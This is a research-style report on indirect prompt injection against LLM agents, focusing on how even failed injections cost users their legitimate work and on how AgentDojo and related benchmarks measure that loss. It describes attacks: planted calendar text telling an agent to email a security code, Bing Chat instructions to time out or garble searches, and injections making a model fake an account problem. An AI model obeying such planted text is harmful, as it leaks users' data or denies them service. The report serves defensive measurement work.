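# How Prompt Injection Disrupts an AI Agent's Legitimate Work, Even When the Attack Fails

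## What does it mean for a failed injection to cause a denial of service?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker puts instructions in text that the model will read, and the model may follow them as though they came from the person it works for. Most research concerns injections that succeed, for example by stealing a file or sending a payment to the wrong account. But an injection that fails to achieve the attacker's goal can still ruin the model's original task. The model may refuse, stop or answer the wrong question, leaving the person who set the task with nothing usable. Security specialists call this a denial of service, a term for anything that prevents a system from doing its legitimate work, whether by stopping it, slowing it or exhausting its resources.

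### Agents and the text they read

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as email, a browser or a code runner, and reading their results. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent more fully as a system that perceives inputs from its environment, keeps state between turns, plans sequences of actions towards a goal, and changes its environment through tools or messages to other agents. In practice, the surrounding software runs the model in a loop. It sends the model a prompt, runs whatever tool the model's output names, pastes the result into the next prompt, and repeats until the model produces a final answer.

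Once the tool's output is pasted into the prompt, whoever wrote the fetched web page, email or file has written part of that prompt. If that person put instructions there, the result is an indirect prompt injection, meaning instructions planted by a third party in content that the agent reads while working. The user has done nothing wrong and is often the victim, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks on AI systems that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2.

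A model has no reliable way to ignore orders that turn up in a calendar or a web page, because the user's request and the fetched text reach it in a single stream. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares this with SQL injection, in which attackers typed fragments of database commands into web forms, programs inserted the input directly into a command, and the database executed all of it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which set the structure of the command before any user input goes in, so that the input cannot become a command. The fix depends on SQL having a grammar that distinguishes code from data. Natural language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. The paper cites measurements by Zverev and colleagues, who found that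 neither prompting nor further training reliably gives current models a usable separation between instructions and data.

Whether a sentence is an attack can depend on what the user wanted. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a document that includes an instruction to send the finished report to a certain address. That instruction is text to summarise if the user asked for a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. In this case, the agent can't tell from the sentence alone whether it is an attack, and it can't refuse to read the document because the task requires it.

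### One request, four endings

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents under attack in simulated workplaces, one of which has an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive. The legitimate job the user gives the agent is called the user task. In one example, the user asks how many appointments there are on a given day and for a summary of their descriptions. An injection task is the action the attacker's planted text tries to make the agent perform, such as emailing the user's security code to an address the attacker controls.

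The agent calls the calendar tool and receives the day's entries, one of which has an instruction in its description to email a security code to a stranger. The agent may or may not send the email, and separately, it may or may not give the user a correct summary.

| | The user gets a correct summary | The user gets no correct summary |
|---|---|---|
| **The code goes to the stranger** | Both succeed. The agent sends the email, then summarises the day, and the user notices nothing. | Only the attacker succeeds. The agent sends the email and never gets back to the appointments. |
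| **The code stays private** | Only the user succeeds. The agent treats the planted text as an oddity in one entry and reports the day. | **Double failure.** No email goes out and no usable summary comes back. |

This report is mainly about the outcome in the bottom right-hand cell, which can happen in several ways that look much alike to the user. The agent may decide that the calendar is unsafe and refuse the whole request, or a separate filter may detect the planted text and end the run. The agent may also start looking for the code, fail to find it, and finish with a message about the code instead of the appointments.

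Researchers do sort results this way, though often for another purpose. *SkillHarm* (2026), a study of attacks carried in an agent's "skills" (bundles of instructions it loads when needed), divides every run into the same four outcomes. It does so to assess stealth, because an attack that ruins the user's task is much easier to notice than one that leaves a plausible result. Among runs in which the attack succeeded, the user's task also succeeded in 48.1% under one type of attack and 37.9% under another. The user's task therefore failed in more than half of the successful attacks of each type, which an attacker trying to go unnoticed would consider a flaw. When the attack and the user's task both fail, ordinarily neither the attacker nor the user gets what they wanted.

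When both the attack and the user's task fail, the injection may not have caused the task to fail, because the agent might have failed anyway. In 2024, the models that Debenedetti and colleagues tested solved fewer than 66% of the tasks with no attack present, and an agent that fails a task without an attack will usually fail it with a hostile entry in the calendar too. Showing that the injection caused the failure therefore requires comparing the same agent on the same request with and without the planted text, over many runs because its behaviour varies. If the agent summarises the clean calendar nine times in ten and the poisoned one five times in ten, the planted text has prevented four summaries in ten, regardless of what happened to the security code.

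An agent can also appear to resist an injection when it lacked the skill to reach the screen or message that contained it. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a test of agents that operate Android apps, therefore excludes such runs from its scores.

### Why the usual score misses it

Computer security traditionally protects three properties. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information receive it. Integrity means that data and actions stay as their rightful owners intend. Availability means that the system works when its users need it. In the calendar example, emailing a code to a stranger breaches confidentiality because the stranger receives the code, and integrity because the user never authorised the email. Leaving the user without a summary that morning is a loss of availability.

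The distinction between a denial of service and an integrity violation is not sharp. Suppose the agent keeps the code private but returns a summary with two meetings missing. Vassilev and colleagues classify incorrect summaries as integrity violations when an attacker sets out to produce them. But the service has still failed the user who relied on the summary, arguably worse than if the agent had openly refused, because nothing warns her to check the calendar herself.

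Much work on prompt injection leaves out availability from the start. Narisetty and colleagues describe what they call the standard threat model, which specifies what a defence must protect and against whom. It lists two assets, the integrity of consequential actions and the confidentiality of data within the agent's reach. Leaving out availability is defensible, since a leaked code or a false payment is usually worse than a missing summary, but it affects how results are scored. The main measure in this literature is the targeted attack success rate, the share of attacked cases in which the agent carries out the injection task. In the table above, that rate distinguishes the top row from the bottom row but does not distinguish between the columns.

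Suppose two agents each face the poisoned calendar 100 times, and both send the code 5 times. In the other 95 runs, the first agent delivers 90 good summaries and the second delivers 40. Both have an attack success rate of 5%, so a buyer who saw only that number would think them equally good. An agent that refused every request would get the best possible score. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) is one of several recent papers that object to this way of judging agents. Its threat model acknowledges that blanket refusal may reduce attack success, but counts the user's uncompleted task as a violation in its own right. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), which proposes a way to train agents to resist injection, likewise requires the defender both to keep the agent from being hijacked and to preserve, as far as possible, its ability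 to finish what the user asked.

*CT0* (2026), a report on an AI model for cybersecurity, tested agents on 32 AgentDojo tasks, with and without a guard that inspected tool results and proposed actions. One guard cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64. But when there was no attack, it also cut the number of tasks the agents completed from 23 to 13. The samples are small, and the lost tasks are not double failures, since nobody was attacking. Still, the results show that a low attack success rate can coincide with a large loss of legitimate work, which a reader who saw only the first result would miss.

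### Denial as by-product and denial as aim

In the calendar example, the attacker wanted a security code. If the user ends up without a summary, that is a by-product. A different attacker, such as a rival firm, might plant text in the same calendar entry specifically to stop the assistant from working. Similarly, a malware author might want an AI analyst to give up on a file.

Chang and colleagues build this difference into their taxonomy of injections. They call an injection task-disrupting if the attacker intends the user's job to end incomplete or wrong, and task-preserving if he intends it to finish correctly alongside the unauthorised act. They add that disruption "may itself be the goal", but it can also be a side effect. An attacker who has a report sent to himself instead of to the user's supervisor disrupts the task, but his goal is to get the report. Chang and colleagues classify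 three of six publicly documented attacks on real products as task-disrupting, and in all three the attacker sought data or the ability to run commands on the victim's machine.

They also separate the attacker's intention from what the agent then does. An injection still counts as task-preserving even if the agent fails to finish the user's task. This distinction matters when denial of service is a by-product of the attack. The main attack in AgentDojo tells the agent to do the attacker's job before the user's, so the agent can still write the summary afterwards. If it never does, the attacker did not plan that failure.

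Some attackers, or at least some testers, cause denial of service deliberately. *PISmith* (2026), a system that trains one model to attack others, includes two categories of injection task designed to deny service. In one, the injected text gets the model to turn the user away by citing an invented account problem, such as an expired subscription. In the other, the model pretends to have a technical failure.

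If the injection task is "make the assistant refuse", a refusal is a success for the attacker, and the case belongs in the upper right-hand cell of the table with the other attacker-only outcomes. Strictly scored, a double failure is therefore a denial of service that the test did not count among the attacker's goals. The score can be wrong about the real attacker, who might ask for a security code because he expects the agent to refuse and abandon the rest of its work. The log would then show a failed theft even though he had achieved his goal.

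The user has no summary in either case. She cannot tell from the empty reply what the attacker intended, and asking again may not help, because the hostile entry is still in the calendar. Knowing the attacker's intention helps a good deal in predicting what he will try next and how hard he will try, but much less in determining what the user has lost.

### Where the idea comes from

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* and listed availability among its threats, along with data theft, fraud and malware. They wrote that an attacker might make a model useless to its user or block one particular capability. The attacker might also corrupt what passes between the model and its tools, which they thought more dangerous because it is harder to see.

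They then tried it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which ran on GPT-4 at the time. They placed instructions in the hidden comments of web pages stored on their own machine, and the assistant read these through the sidebar of Microsoft's browser. Five attacks went after its ability to do its job:

- An instruction to perform long background tasks before answering often made the assistant time out with no answer at all.
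- An instruction that exploited a special marker the model could not handle often left the user with bare search links and no text.
- An instruction not to use the search tool often worked, though not consistently.
- An instruction to garble search queries with look-alike characters produced useless results, and the assistant sometimes made up an answer and cited an unrelated page in support.
- An instruction to corrupt the search results before reading them slowed the assistant down and could also lead to invented summaries.

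Greshake and colleagues demonstrated these attacks but left success rates to later work, so the evidence is no more precise than "often", for one product in early 2023. False content would normally count as manipulation, but they classified the made-up answers as an availability problem because they were a by-product of breaking the search feature. They too had to choose between classifying by what the attacker set out to do and by what the user received, and they chose the attacker's aim.

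In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues define an availability breakdown as an attack that seeks to disrupt other people's "timely and consistent access" to a system's outputs or functions, and they include a separate entry for indirect prompt injection attacks of this kind. The techniques listed there (time-consuming background tasks, inhibited capabilities and disruptive output formatting) are the ones from the Bing Chat tests, so the entry gives the idea official recognition but adds no new evidence for it. Because the definition depends on the attacker's intent, read literally it covers a rival firm that wants to stop the calendar assistant but not a thief who stops it by accident.

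A year after the Bing Chat experiments, Debenedetti and colleagues studied something closer to accidental denial of service. Their attackers wanted codes, money and bookings, and none of the planted text in their main attack contained an instruction to stop working. They still counted how many user tasks the agents completed under attack, and said the result could be read as a measure of robustness to denial of service.

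## How is the loss of useful work measured?

Comparing an agent's work with and without the planted text requires a reliable way to tell whether each attempt succeeded. The AgentDojo benchmark (Debenedetti et al.) provides one, and many later papers reuse its tasks. They also reuse its terms, but sometimes with different meanings, so "utility under attack" may measure different things in different papers.

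### How AgentDojo tests an agent

AgentDojo has four environments: an office with email, a calendar and a cloud drive; a Slack messaging workspace; a travel agency; and a bank. Each contains invented data, and the agent gets a total of 74 tools across the four environments to read or change that data. The environments are stateful, so an email the agent sends or a payment it makes early in a run is still there at the end. User tasks can take up to 18 tool calls.

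Each user task has a utility function, a short piece of code that returns pass or fail based on the agent's final answer and the state of the environment before and after the run. For a request to summarise appointments, the answer matters most, while for a request to pay a bill, the code can check the account for the payment. Each injection task has a security function that similarly checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Some other tests use a second language model to judge the outcome, but Debenedetti and colleagues avoided this because text that hijacks the agent might also affect the model judging it.

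The test turns the 97 user tasks into 629 attacked cases by pairing every user task with every injection task in the same environment. The office environment, for example, has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, which give 240 cases. Each user task also comes with a list of tool calls that solves it. The test uses this list to plant the attacker's text in a result that the agent needs to read, so an agent that approaches the task sensibly will see it.

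Checking results with code is repeatable but coarse. A refusal, an empty reply and a summary with one meeting missing all score zero, and a slow, expensive success scores the same as a quick one. An attack that is scored as failed can also do harm. One travel injection task tells the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and to email the user's personal information to the attacker. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that Debenedetti and colleagues studied most closely, never did both, so the attack's success rate was 0%, but it often did one of the two. If the user's own booking also failed, the run would count as a failure for both the user and the attacker, even though the agent had carried out one of the attacker's two instructions.

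An agent can also do badly on AgentDojo because it is careful. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) trained one model to write injections against others, and found that Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification before acting. AgentDojo is designed for agents that act at once, so these questions disrupted the test, although a real user could have answered them.

### The three rates

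AgentDojo's results come down to three fractions:

- Benign utility = user tasks solved with no attack ÷ all user tasks
- Utility under attack = attacked cases in which the agent solves the user task ÷ all attacked cases
- Targeted attack success rate = attacked cases in which the agent carries out the injection task ÷ all attacked cases

Utility under attack falls whenever planted text stops the agent from finishing the user's job, which is why Debenedetti and colleagues interpret it as a measure of robustness to denial of service. But a weak agent also scores low on it. Command R+, one of the models they tested, solved about 25% of cases both with and without the attack, so the attack barely affected its performance. Utility loss, which is benign utility minus utility under attack, distinguishes disruption by the attack from poor performance that was already there.

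One minus utility under attack is sometimes reported as the "untargeted attack success rate." The name is misleading because the rate includes failures that the attack didn't cause. When the attacker's request was planted as a bare to-do item, GPT-4o's untargeted rate was 32.75%, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. But GPT-4o failed 31% of the time with no attack, so the difference is within that margin. Someone who saw only the untargeted rate would think that a nearly harmless sentence had ruined a third of the agent's work.

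### Why the headline rates don't give the number of double failures

Suppose a paper reports utility under attack of 60% and a targeted attack success rate of 15%. Call these U and A. Neither rate says how often both sides failed. Let B be the share of cases in which both the user and the attacker succeeded, and D the share of double failures. Adding U and A counts the B cases twice, so the share in which at least one side succeeded is U + A − B. Everything else is a double failure:

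D = 1 − U − A + B

The two headline rates only narrow B to between zero and 15%. It is zero if the agent never completes both tasks in one run, and 15% if the agent also completes the user's task every time an attack succeeds. Double failures therefore lie between 25% and 40%.

| Outcome | If both never succeed together | If every successful attack spares the user's task |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 0% | 15% |
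| Only the user succeeds | 60% | 45% |
| Only the attacker succeeds | 15% | 0% |
| Double failure | 25% | 40% |

D is at least 1 − U − A (or zero, if that is negative) and at most 1 minus the larger of U and A. This range can be too wide to be much use. For GPT-4o under AgentDojo's main attack, U was 50.1% and A was 47.7%, so D, the share of double failures, could have been anywhere from 2% to 50%.

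Suppose the agent in the table fails 20% of its tasks when nobody is attacking. Double failures then exceed ordinary failures by 5 percentage points at the low end of the range and by 20 at the high end. At the low end, most of the lost work would have come from successful hijackings, and a defence that stopped the agent from obeying the attacker might recover much of it. At the high end, all of the lost work would have come from runs in which the attack failed, so a defence that did only that would recover none of it. The two cases call for different remedies, even though their headline rates are the same.

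Papers should therefore report all four counts in the two-by-two table. This requires no extra testing, since the tester has already run both checks on every case.

### What counts as a completed user task

The bounds above assume that utility under attack includes runs in which the attacker also succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues define it more strictly, as solving the task "without any adversarial side effects". If their figures follow that definition, no run counts towards both U and A, so double failures are exactly 1 − U − A, or 25% in the example.

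The evidence suggests that utility figures on AgentDojo's tasks don't consistently exclude runs in which the attack succeeded. The AgentDojo paper describes the utility check and the security check as separate functions. A utility function could reject stray changes, since it has the state before and after the run, but a check on a calendar summary would miss an extra email unless its programmer had thought to look for one. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) provides stronger evidence. It reports attacks on agents in three of AgentDojo's four environments, using planted text formatted to look like part of the agent's own conversation. With the model GLM-4.5, one such attack succeeded in 48.1% of cases, while utility was 67.9%. These add up to 116%, so at least 16% of cases must count towards both.

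The UK government's version of AgentDojo, in its Inspect library of AI tests, also defines utility under attack without the clause about side effects. One table in the original paper by Debenedetti and colleagues lists a targeted rate of 57.7% for an attack, but this is probably a misprint for 47.7%, the figure elsewhere in the paper. The table therefore probably doesn't support the same definition, even though it puts the targeted rate above the untargeted rate of 49.9% for that attack. None of this shows directly what AgentDojo's code does for each task. But unless a paper says otherwise, it's safer to assume that its utility figure includes runs in which the attacker also succeeded.

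Chen and colleagues use the same name for a different quantity. Their system makes up to 260 attempts on each case, varying the planted text. If any attempts achieve the attacker's goal, the case scores 1 when the agent also completes the user's task in at least one of them, and 0 otherwise. If no attempt achieves the attacker's goal, the case scores 1 when the agent completes the user's task. This is a best case over many attempts, and for GPT-5-nano it was 90.20%, compared with 80.41% with no attack.

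In these figures, the agent does its job better under attack than without it. Chen and colleagues explain the rise by noting that their system rewards planted text that leaves the user's task intact. That is probably part of the reason, but choosing the best of many attempts could produce a rise on its own. For example, an agent that completes a task in half its runs, and is unaffected by the planted text, has a 97% chance of completing the task at least once in five runs. When Chen and colleagues fixed the text in advance and reused it on eight new cases, GPT-4o-mini's utility fell from 75.0% without attack to 37.5%. Eight cases are very few, but this result is closer to what a user would experience, since she sees one run and not the best of 260.

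AgentDojo's rule for combining attacks works in the opposite direction. It counts a pool of attacks as successful on a case if any one of them succeeds. Pooling four phrasings raised GPT-4o's untargeted attack success rate to 68.36%, although none of the four exceeded 50% alone. More attempts can therefore lower the reported utility under AgentDojo's rule, even though they can raise it under another paper's.

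Some papers don't count utility under attack. *AgentArmor* (2025) describes a defence that rejects the agent's whole run when it detects an attack. The paper compares the defence's utility with that of others only on runs without attacks, on the grounds that the other defences don't reject runs, so comparing them under attack would be unfair. This is a reasonable way to measure false alarms, but it leaves out the work lost when the defence correctly detects an attack. Each correct detection ends a run that the user wanted finished, so if such a defence detects 90% of attacks, at most 10% of the attacked runs can end with the user's task done.

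Even a passing result can hide some lost work. *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense*, from the University of Illinois, points out that an agent that doesn't obey a planted instruction may have treated it as data or may have ignored it. Suppose a user asks for a translation of a letter, and the agent translates everything except one sentence that looked like an order. The attack has failed, and a utility function that checks only for a few key facts elsewhere in the letter will count the user's task as a success.

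### Averages over unequal environments

Benign utility is averaged over user tasks, but utility under attack is averaged over cases, and the environments contribute different shares of each. The banking environment has 16 of the 97 user tasks but 144 of the 629 cases, because it has the most injection tasks. This difference in weighting can make utility appear to fall under attack when it hasn't. The table below shows this with invented success rates that the planted text does not affect.

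| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | Attacked cases | Success rate, with or without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (the office) | 40 | 6 | 240 | 90% |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | 80% |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | 60% |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | 50% |
| Average over user tasks | 97 | | | 75.1% |
| Average over cases | | | 629 | 72.5% |

The difference of about 2.5 points looks like a small but real loss from the attack, and it comes entirely from the arithmetic.

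The error can also have the opposite sign. NIST's modified copy of the benchmark, *AgentDojo-Inspect*, added injection tasks about mass data theft to the office environment, and the original project has since adopted them. The office environment now has 14 injection tasks and accounts for 560 of the 949 cases. It is also the easiest environment in this example, so with the same success rates, the average over cases is 78.4%, and a harmless injection would appear to improve the agent by more than 3 points.

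Published results differ in whether they weight benign utility and utility under attack the same way. The original AgentDojo paper, by Debenedetti and colleagues, evidently does. It gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet a benign utility of 78.22%, which is 492 out of 629 and doesn't match any whole number of tasks out of 97. The project's leaderboard, as quoted in the UK government's documentation for the benchmark, uses different weights for the two measures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's benign utility there is 88.66%, or 86 out of 97, while its utility under attack is 77.27%, or 486 out of 629. Chen and colleagues also use different weights, averaging benign utility over 97 tasks and utility under attack over 949 cases. The choice of weights barely affects GPT-4o's benign utility, which is 69.0% or 69.1%, but a reader can't know whether this holds for another model without seeing the results for each environment.

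A simple fix is to calculate the loss for each user task first, by comparing its result without an attack to the share of attacked cases in which the agent still completes it, and then average the losses across tasks. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation concluded from its experiments on agent hijacking that attack success rates for particular tasks can be informative alongside the overall rate. The same applies to measures of lost work.

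The version of the benchmark also matters. The UK government's documentation reports a new run of GPT-4o in 2025 with utility under attack of 49.4%, almost the same as the original 50.1%, but a targeted attack success rate of 31.4% instead of 47.7%. By the formula above, the smallest possible share of double failures rises from 2% to 19% for the same model and nominally the same attack. The documentation gives no reason for the change, though the added office cases may be part of it.

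### The same task with and without the attack

A difference between two averages can also conceal how many tasks the attack spoiled. Suppose an agent solves 80 of 100 cases without the attack and 60 with it. It may have lost 20 cases and gained none. Or it may have lost 30 and gained 10, perhaps because its behaviour varies from run to run. The utility loss is 20 points either way. A paired measure compares each case with its own result without attack:

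Paired loss = cases solved without attack but failed with it ÷ cases solved without attack

This gives 20 out of 80 (25%) in the first situation and 30 out of 80 (37.5%) in the second. Adding the targeted result to the same record shows how many of these newly failed cases were double failures or hijackings, counted separately, which the two-by-two table alone cannot show.

Comparing single runs can overstate the damage from an attack, because an agent's results vary from run to run anyway. An agent that has an 80% chance of succeeding on each task will solve a task in one run and fail it in the next 16% of the time, with no attack in either. A paired loss based on one clean run and one attacked run would wrongly include these failures. The tester can measure this background rate by running the clean tasks twice and comparing the two runs in the same way.

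An even better method is to run each case many times and estimate how often the agent succeeds. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security test for systems with several agents, uses a measure called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k runs. If the agent succeeded in c of n runs, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k of the c successful runs divided by the number of ways to choose k of all n runs. The agent in the earlier example summarises the clean calendar in 9 of 10 runs and the poisoned one in 5 of 10. For three runs, the estimate is 84/120, or 70%, for the clean calendar and 10/120, or 8%, for the poisoned one. The loss is 40 points on a single run, but 62 points for someone who needs the summary three mornings in a row.

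The loss is much smaller for a user who can recognise a bad summary and ask again. Among the same ten runs on the poisoned calendar, 92% of the possible sets of three contain at least one good summary, compared with 100% for the clean calendar. The same agent under the same attack therefore loses 8, 40 or 62 percentage points, depending on how the user relies on it. These figures assume that the runs are independent, which may not be true if the same planted text keeps causing the same mistake.

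The cases in AgentDojo aren't independent either. Each of the 40 office tasks originally appeared in 6 cases, so an agent that fails a task because it can't read the calendar properly will fail all 6. The cases also share injection tasks, so one especially disruptive instruction can cause failures in many of them. Debenedetti and colleagues give Claude 3.5 Sonnet's benign utility a margin of error of 3.2 points, which is what the standard formula gives for 629 independent results. If there were only 97 independent results, the margin would be about 8 points. For utility under attack, the right margin is probably between the two, because different planted texts can affect the same user task differently.

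Chen and colleagues compare attacks with McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results that uses only the pairs whose two results differ. With 30 cases lost and 10 gained, for example, the test statistic is (30 − 10)² ÷ (30 + 10) = 10, well above the usual threshold of 3.84. The test treats the pairs as independent of one another. To allow for pairs that share a user task, a tester can resample whole tasks with all their cases, instead of single cases, when estimating the margin of error. Repeating the runs isn't especially expensive. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues put the cost of a full run on GPT-4o at about $35 with attacks and $4 without, so ten repetitions of both would have cost about $390.

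Pairing also gives a better way to deal with agents that cannot do a task. *Harness Matters* (2026), a study of web agents, excludes cases that failed for lack of ability before calculating how often the agent's defences held, much as *MobileWorldSafety* does. That suits a study of defences, but the same rule would be risky when measuring lost work. An agent confused by the planted text may look just like one that could never do the task, and excluding both would remove some of the double failures from the count. Checking whether the agent can do the task without the attack distinguishes the two.

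### Scores that combine security and utility

Some papers combine security and useful work into one number to rank agents or defences. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024) introduced net resilient performance, which multiplies the agent's performance without attack by one minus the attack success rate. It measures performance with no attacks or defences in place, so the score leaves out work that the agent loses under attack. An agent that solves 80% of tasks without attack but refuses every request whenever it detects an injection would score 80%, the same as an agent that also solves 80% without attack but resists every injection and loses no work.

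*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025), which tests agents that reach their tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol, objects to using performance without attack in net resilient performance. It keeps the measure's name but uses the share of user tasks completed under attack instead. *AgentAntibody* (2026), a paper on a defence that adapts to attacks over time, takes the harmonic mean of performance under attack and one minus the attack success rate. The harmonic mean is an average that stays low if either part is low.

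These choices can reverse a ranking of agents. For example, two hypothetical agents might each solve 80% of tasks without an attack. When attacked, the first never obeys the attacker but loses a quarter of its work, while the second loses no work but obeys the attacker in a quarter of cases.

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Performance without attack | 80% | 80% |
| Performance under attack | 60% | 80% |
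| Attack success rate | 0% | 25% |
| *Agent Security Bench* score | 80% | 60% |
| *MCP Security Bench* score | 60% | 60% |
| *AgentAntibody* score | 75% | 77% |

The first agent scores higher on one measure, ties on another and scores slightly lower on the last. None of these is the correct ranking, because that depends on how harmful a leak is compared with an unfinished task. The balance is very different for a bank than for someone summarising restaurant reviews, but each formula applies the same weighting to every user.

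Combined scores are less misleading when the separate rates appear beside them. *Kairos* (2026), a paper on a defence that checks an agent's actions before they take effect, uses net resilient performance as its main measure but also reports benign utility, utility under attack and attack success. The separate rates show that, on a set of open-ended tasks, two rival defences had attack success rates about as low as those of the paper's own defence, but agents using them completed only 0.6% and 5.8% of user tasks under attack.

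The *MCP Security Bench* formula multiplies the rate at which the user succeeds by the rate at which the attacker fails. The product equals the share of cases in which both happen only if the two outcomes are independent. If utility under attack is 60% and attack success is 15%, the product is 51%, but the true share could be anywhere from 45% to 60%. A tester who has checked every case for both outcomes can count that share directly.

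## How much work is lost under attack?

When Debenedetti and colleagues first ran AgentDojo in 2024, most models lost between 10 and 25 percentage points of utility under attack. Later tests have found a much wider range, from one agent that lost nearly 59 points to a few that did slightly better under attack than without it.

Some of this loss comes from agents that carried out the attacker's task, and some from agents that didn't. The drop in utility and the attack success rate can't separate the two exactly, but they do set a minimum for the work lost to failed attacks. Suppose an agent's utility falls by 30 points and the attack succeeds in 17% of cases. Even if every successful attack stopped the agent from completing a user task it would otherwise have finished, that would explain only 17 of the 30 points, so at least 13 must come from failed attacks.

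### Results from four newer studies

In the ChatInject study, Chang and colleagues tested six openly available models in AgentDojo's Slack, travel and banking environments. They compared their disguised text with a plain order to ignore earlier instructions and with longer texts containing an invented conversation.

Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, ran five attacks on agents in all four AgentDojo environments, using four models. One of the attacks, their own ICoA, directs the agent to do the attacker's task and then return to the user's, so that the final reply looks normal.

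*ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 728 cases built from AgentDojo's tasks. It mainly studies agents that ask the user a question and receive the attacker's text along with the answer. The table below uses its results from the ordinary test, in which the attacker's text is in a tool result.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 60 open-ended tasks in online shopping, software repositories and daily chores. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's, and the agent can't plan all the steps in advance. Each task includes a legitimate instruction from a third party, such as a request to enter a one-time password, so an agent that ignores all third-party instructions will fail.

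The table gives selected results for agents with no added defences, in percentages and percentage points. The "important note" is AgentDojo's main attack, which poses as a message from the user. The last column is the loss minus the attack success rate, or zero if that is negative. Because of rounding, some losses differ by 0.1 from what the displayed figures would give.

| Study | Model | Attack | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Loss | Attack success | Minimum lost to failed attacks |
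|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debenedetti and colleagues | GPT-4o | Important note | 69.0 | 50.1 | 18.9 | 47.7 | 0 |
| Chang and colleagues | Qwen-3 | Plain order | 80.7 | 50.9 | 29.8 | 17.5 | 12.3 |
| | Qwen-3 | ChatInject with a tool-use cue | 80.7 | 22.9 | 57.8 | 69.4 | 0 |
| | GPT-oss | Plain order | 66.7 | 19.6 | 47.1 | 0.3 | 46.8 |
| | GLM-4.5 | Plain order | 86.0 | 78.4 | 7.6 | 0.3 | 7.3 |
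| | Llama-4 | Plain order | 22.8 | 16.5 | 6.3 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen3-235B | Bare to-do item | 89.7 | 82.9 | 6.8 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| | Qwen3-235B | Important note | 89.7 | 55.2 | 34.5 | 37.6 | 0 |
| | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Important note | 73.2 | 39.7 | 33.5 | 41.8 | 0 |
| Sehwag and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Text in a tool result | 86.4 | 81.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 4.9 |
| | GPT-5.4 | Text in a tool result | 88.5 | 84.6 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
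| | Claude Opus 4.7 | Text in a tool result | 97.8 | 93.7 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| | o3 | Text in a tool result | 44.0 | 42.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0 |
| | DeepSeek V3.2 | Text in a tool result | 80.1 | 28.2 | 51.9 | 65.4 | 0 |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | Important note | 61.7 | 50.0 | 11.6 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Important note | 71.7 | 70.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| | GPT-5-mini | Important note | 65.0 | 64.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
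| | GPT-4o | Important note | 53.3 | 55.5 | −2.2 | 37.8 | 0 |
| | Gemini-2.5 Pro | Important note | 51.7 | 57.0 | −5.3 | 20.6 | 0 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | Important note | 10.0 | 6.2 | 3.9 | 11.9 | 0 |

Comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between studies, but weighting can still distort them. The clean scores from Chang and colleagues appear to cover 57 user tasks, and those from Lee and colleagues 97, because the scores match whole numbers of tasks out of those totals. Their scores under attack cover 389 and 949 cases, respectively, which weight the environments differently from the clean scores. A loss of a few points in either study could therefore come from the weighting. The other two newer studies weight both scores the same way.

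The same attack on nominally the same model can give very different results. Chang and colleagues found that ChatInject succeeded against Qwen-3 in 54.8% of cases and cut its utility from 80.7% to 28.3%. When Lee and colleagues ran their version on Qwen3-235B, it succeeded in 17.1% of cases and cut utility from 89.7% to 69.6%. Lee and colleagues included AgentDojo's office environment, where their own attack succeeded much less often than elsewhere, and the two teams ran the model on different systems, so neither drop in utility can be taken as a general figure for Qwen-3.

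### How much of the loss comes from successful attacks

Many of the largest losses occur where attacks often succeed. In tests by Sehwag and colleagues, DeepSeek V3.2 obeyed the attacker in 65.4% of cases and lost 51.9 points of utility, Qwen3-235B obeyed in 41.9% and lost 37.2 points, and Qwen3-32B obeyed in 18.7% and lost 16.6 points. The other seven models obeyed in 11.1% of cases or fewer, and none lost more than 4.9 points. The correlation between attack success and utility loss across all ten models is 0.99, although the first three account for most of it.

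Lee and colleagues also found that attacks with higher success rates tended to do more damage to the user's task. Utility fell in all 19 combinations of model and attack they tested, though in one case by only 0.2 points. Under the important note attack, Qwen3-235B lost 34.5 points of utility and followed the attacker's instructions in 37.6% of cases. That is close to one lost task per successful attack, though the lost tasks and the successful attacks may not be the same cases.

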